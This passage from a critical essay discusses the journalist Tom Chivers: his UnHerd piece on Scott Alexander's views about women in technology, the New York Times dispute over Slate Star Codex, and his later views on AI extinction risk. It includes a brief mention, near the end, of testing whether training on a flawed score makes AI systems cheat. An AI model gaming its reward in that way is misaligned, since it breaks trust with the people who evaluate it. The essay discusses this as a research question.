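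Two years later, in an article for UnHerd, Chivers (2021) "nervously" admitted that Alexander had persuaded him about women in technology. Alexander argues that discrimination alone cannot explain why engineering is still about 80 per cent male, because women now make up half of new medical and law students and most new psychologists, though those professions once shut them out. He thinks women are, on average, more interested in working with people, and men in working with things. Medicine seems to fit this pattern, since most psychiatrists are women and most surgeons are men. Chivers says we must suppose either that radiologists are much more sexist than psychiatrists or that some other major factor is involved.

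There probably is another factor, but it doesn't have to be a natural difference in interests. Upbringing could shape interests, and working hours could make some specialities harder to combine with having children. Chivers presents the argument as part of the explanation and sends doubtful readers to the original. He adds that Alexander has also moved him in a liberal direction, by convincing him that trigger warnings are good, so Alexander's influence on him doesn't always push the same way.

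### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

The UnHerd article was about a dispute in which Chivers had played a small part. In June 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, told Alexander that he was writing about Slate Star Codex and how well the Rationalists had predicted the Covid pandemic. Chivers spoke to Metz, then assured Alexander and the others as best he could that the article would be in good faith. Metz and the paper then said they would print Alexander's real name. Alexander thought this would endanger his relationships with his patients. He took down the blog and later gave up his job.

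The article appeared in February 2021 under the title "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander called it negative and pointed out that he had never worked in the technology industry, although his blog was popular there. Chivers thought the article came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". Metz had written that Alexander aligned himself with Charles Murray, who proposed a link between race and IQ. Chivers says that in the post in question Alexander agreed with Murray only that genes play some part in poverty, and did not mention race.

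Metz suggested more broadly that the community leads people towards dangerous opinions. Chivers answers with a 2019 survey of the blog's readers, in which liberals and social democrats outnumbered conservatives by eight to one and neoreactionaries only slightly outnumbered Marxists. This is good evidence against the idea that the readers are secretly fascists, but weaker evidence about whether the blog changes people's opinions, because a single survey cannot show whose opinions have changed. Chivers believes that the blog does change opinions, and that this is why partisans find Alexander so threatening. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) cheerfully accepts that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, since some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things, but he judges the benefit worth the risk.

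A month after the article came out, Chivers told the Effective Altruism Forum that he was reluctant to advise anyone about the press after he "got it so badly wrong". By vouching for Metz, he had gone from writing about the Rationalists to advising them. He had finished the book before then, so the episode cannot have distorted it. But he had trusted Metz too readily, and a critic would say he did the same with the Rationalists.

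A more distant reporter can still hear his subjects' side. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD records a March 2024 meeting where Metz agreed to take critical questions about his article.

Some later accounts are much harsher than Chivers's. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats the fear of superintelligence, along with dreams of immortality and space colonies, as part of an ideology that serves Silicon Valley billionaires. Becker is less likely than Chivers to excuse the Rationalists, but a hostile writer can be tempted to explain why people might want to believe something without asking whether it is true. Becker also disputes the science behind these forecasts, and that part of his case bears on whether Chivers was right.

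### What he has said since

In the early 2021 interview, Chivers called the danger from AI plausible but said he gives his money to fight malaria and parasitic worms. He wondered whether AI safety research might be a case of "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet, which holds £50, and promises to return tomorrow with a trillion times as much. Even if there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is honest, the bet is worth £50,000 on average. Handing over the wallet is obviously silly, so something must be wrong with trusting such calculations when the chances are tiny.

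The comparison doesn't fit his own estimate. A 1 or 2 per cent risk is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much smaller ones. Either he believed his estimate less firmly than his book implied, or he was looking for a way to express a more general unease. He also argued, more convincingly, that a small donation would make little difference to a large research institute but could make one in the fight against malaria. His donations did not follow the Rationalists' priorities, though a complete convert's probably would have.

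Chivers has continued to defend the argument. Ritchie (2023) played a sceptic in *Episode 11* of The Studies Show, the podcast he and Chivers present, and questioned Chivers for over an hour about the AI apocalypse. Since the format required Chivers to take the worried side, the episode is a poor guide to how worried he was.

One listener who commented on The Studies Show's website asked what made claims about extinction more believable than an apocalyptic cult's if nobody could confirm them, and called the appeal to worried experts "mind-bogglingly anti-scientific". If a survey in 1798 had found that 10 per cent of scientists and economists shared Malthus's fear of overpopulation, those 10 per cent would have been wrong.

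This is a strong objection to relying on surveys, as Chivers does in his comparison with road accidents, but it weakens the rest of the argument less. Nobody can confirm an extinction in advance, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to one, such as whether training on a flawed score produces cheating, whereas a cult's prophecy usually can't be tested in this way.

By September 2026, people with much more influence than Chivers were giving higher estimates of the risk than his. Axios reported that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Semafor, where Chivers has worked as a science writer, covered Christiano's and Hinton's warnings that month, but the item had no byline, so it isn't evidence of what Chivers now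 thinks.

These figures make it harder to attribute his verdict to his friendships, since people who have never met his Rationalist friends can arrive at a higher number. But the figures are not fully independent of the Rationalists. Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and helped make its argument famous, and Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Christiano in 2016.
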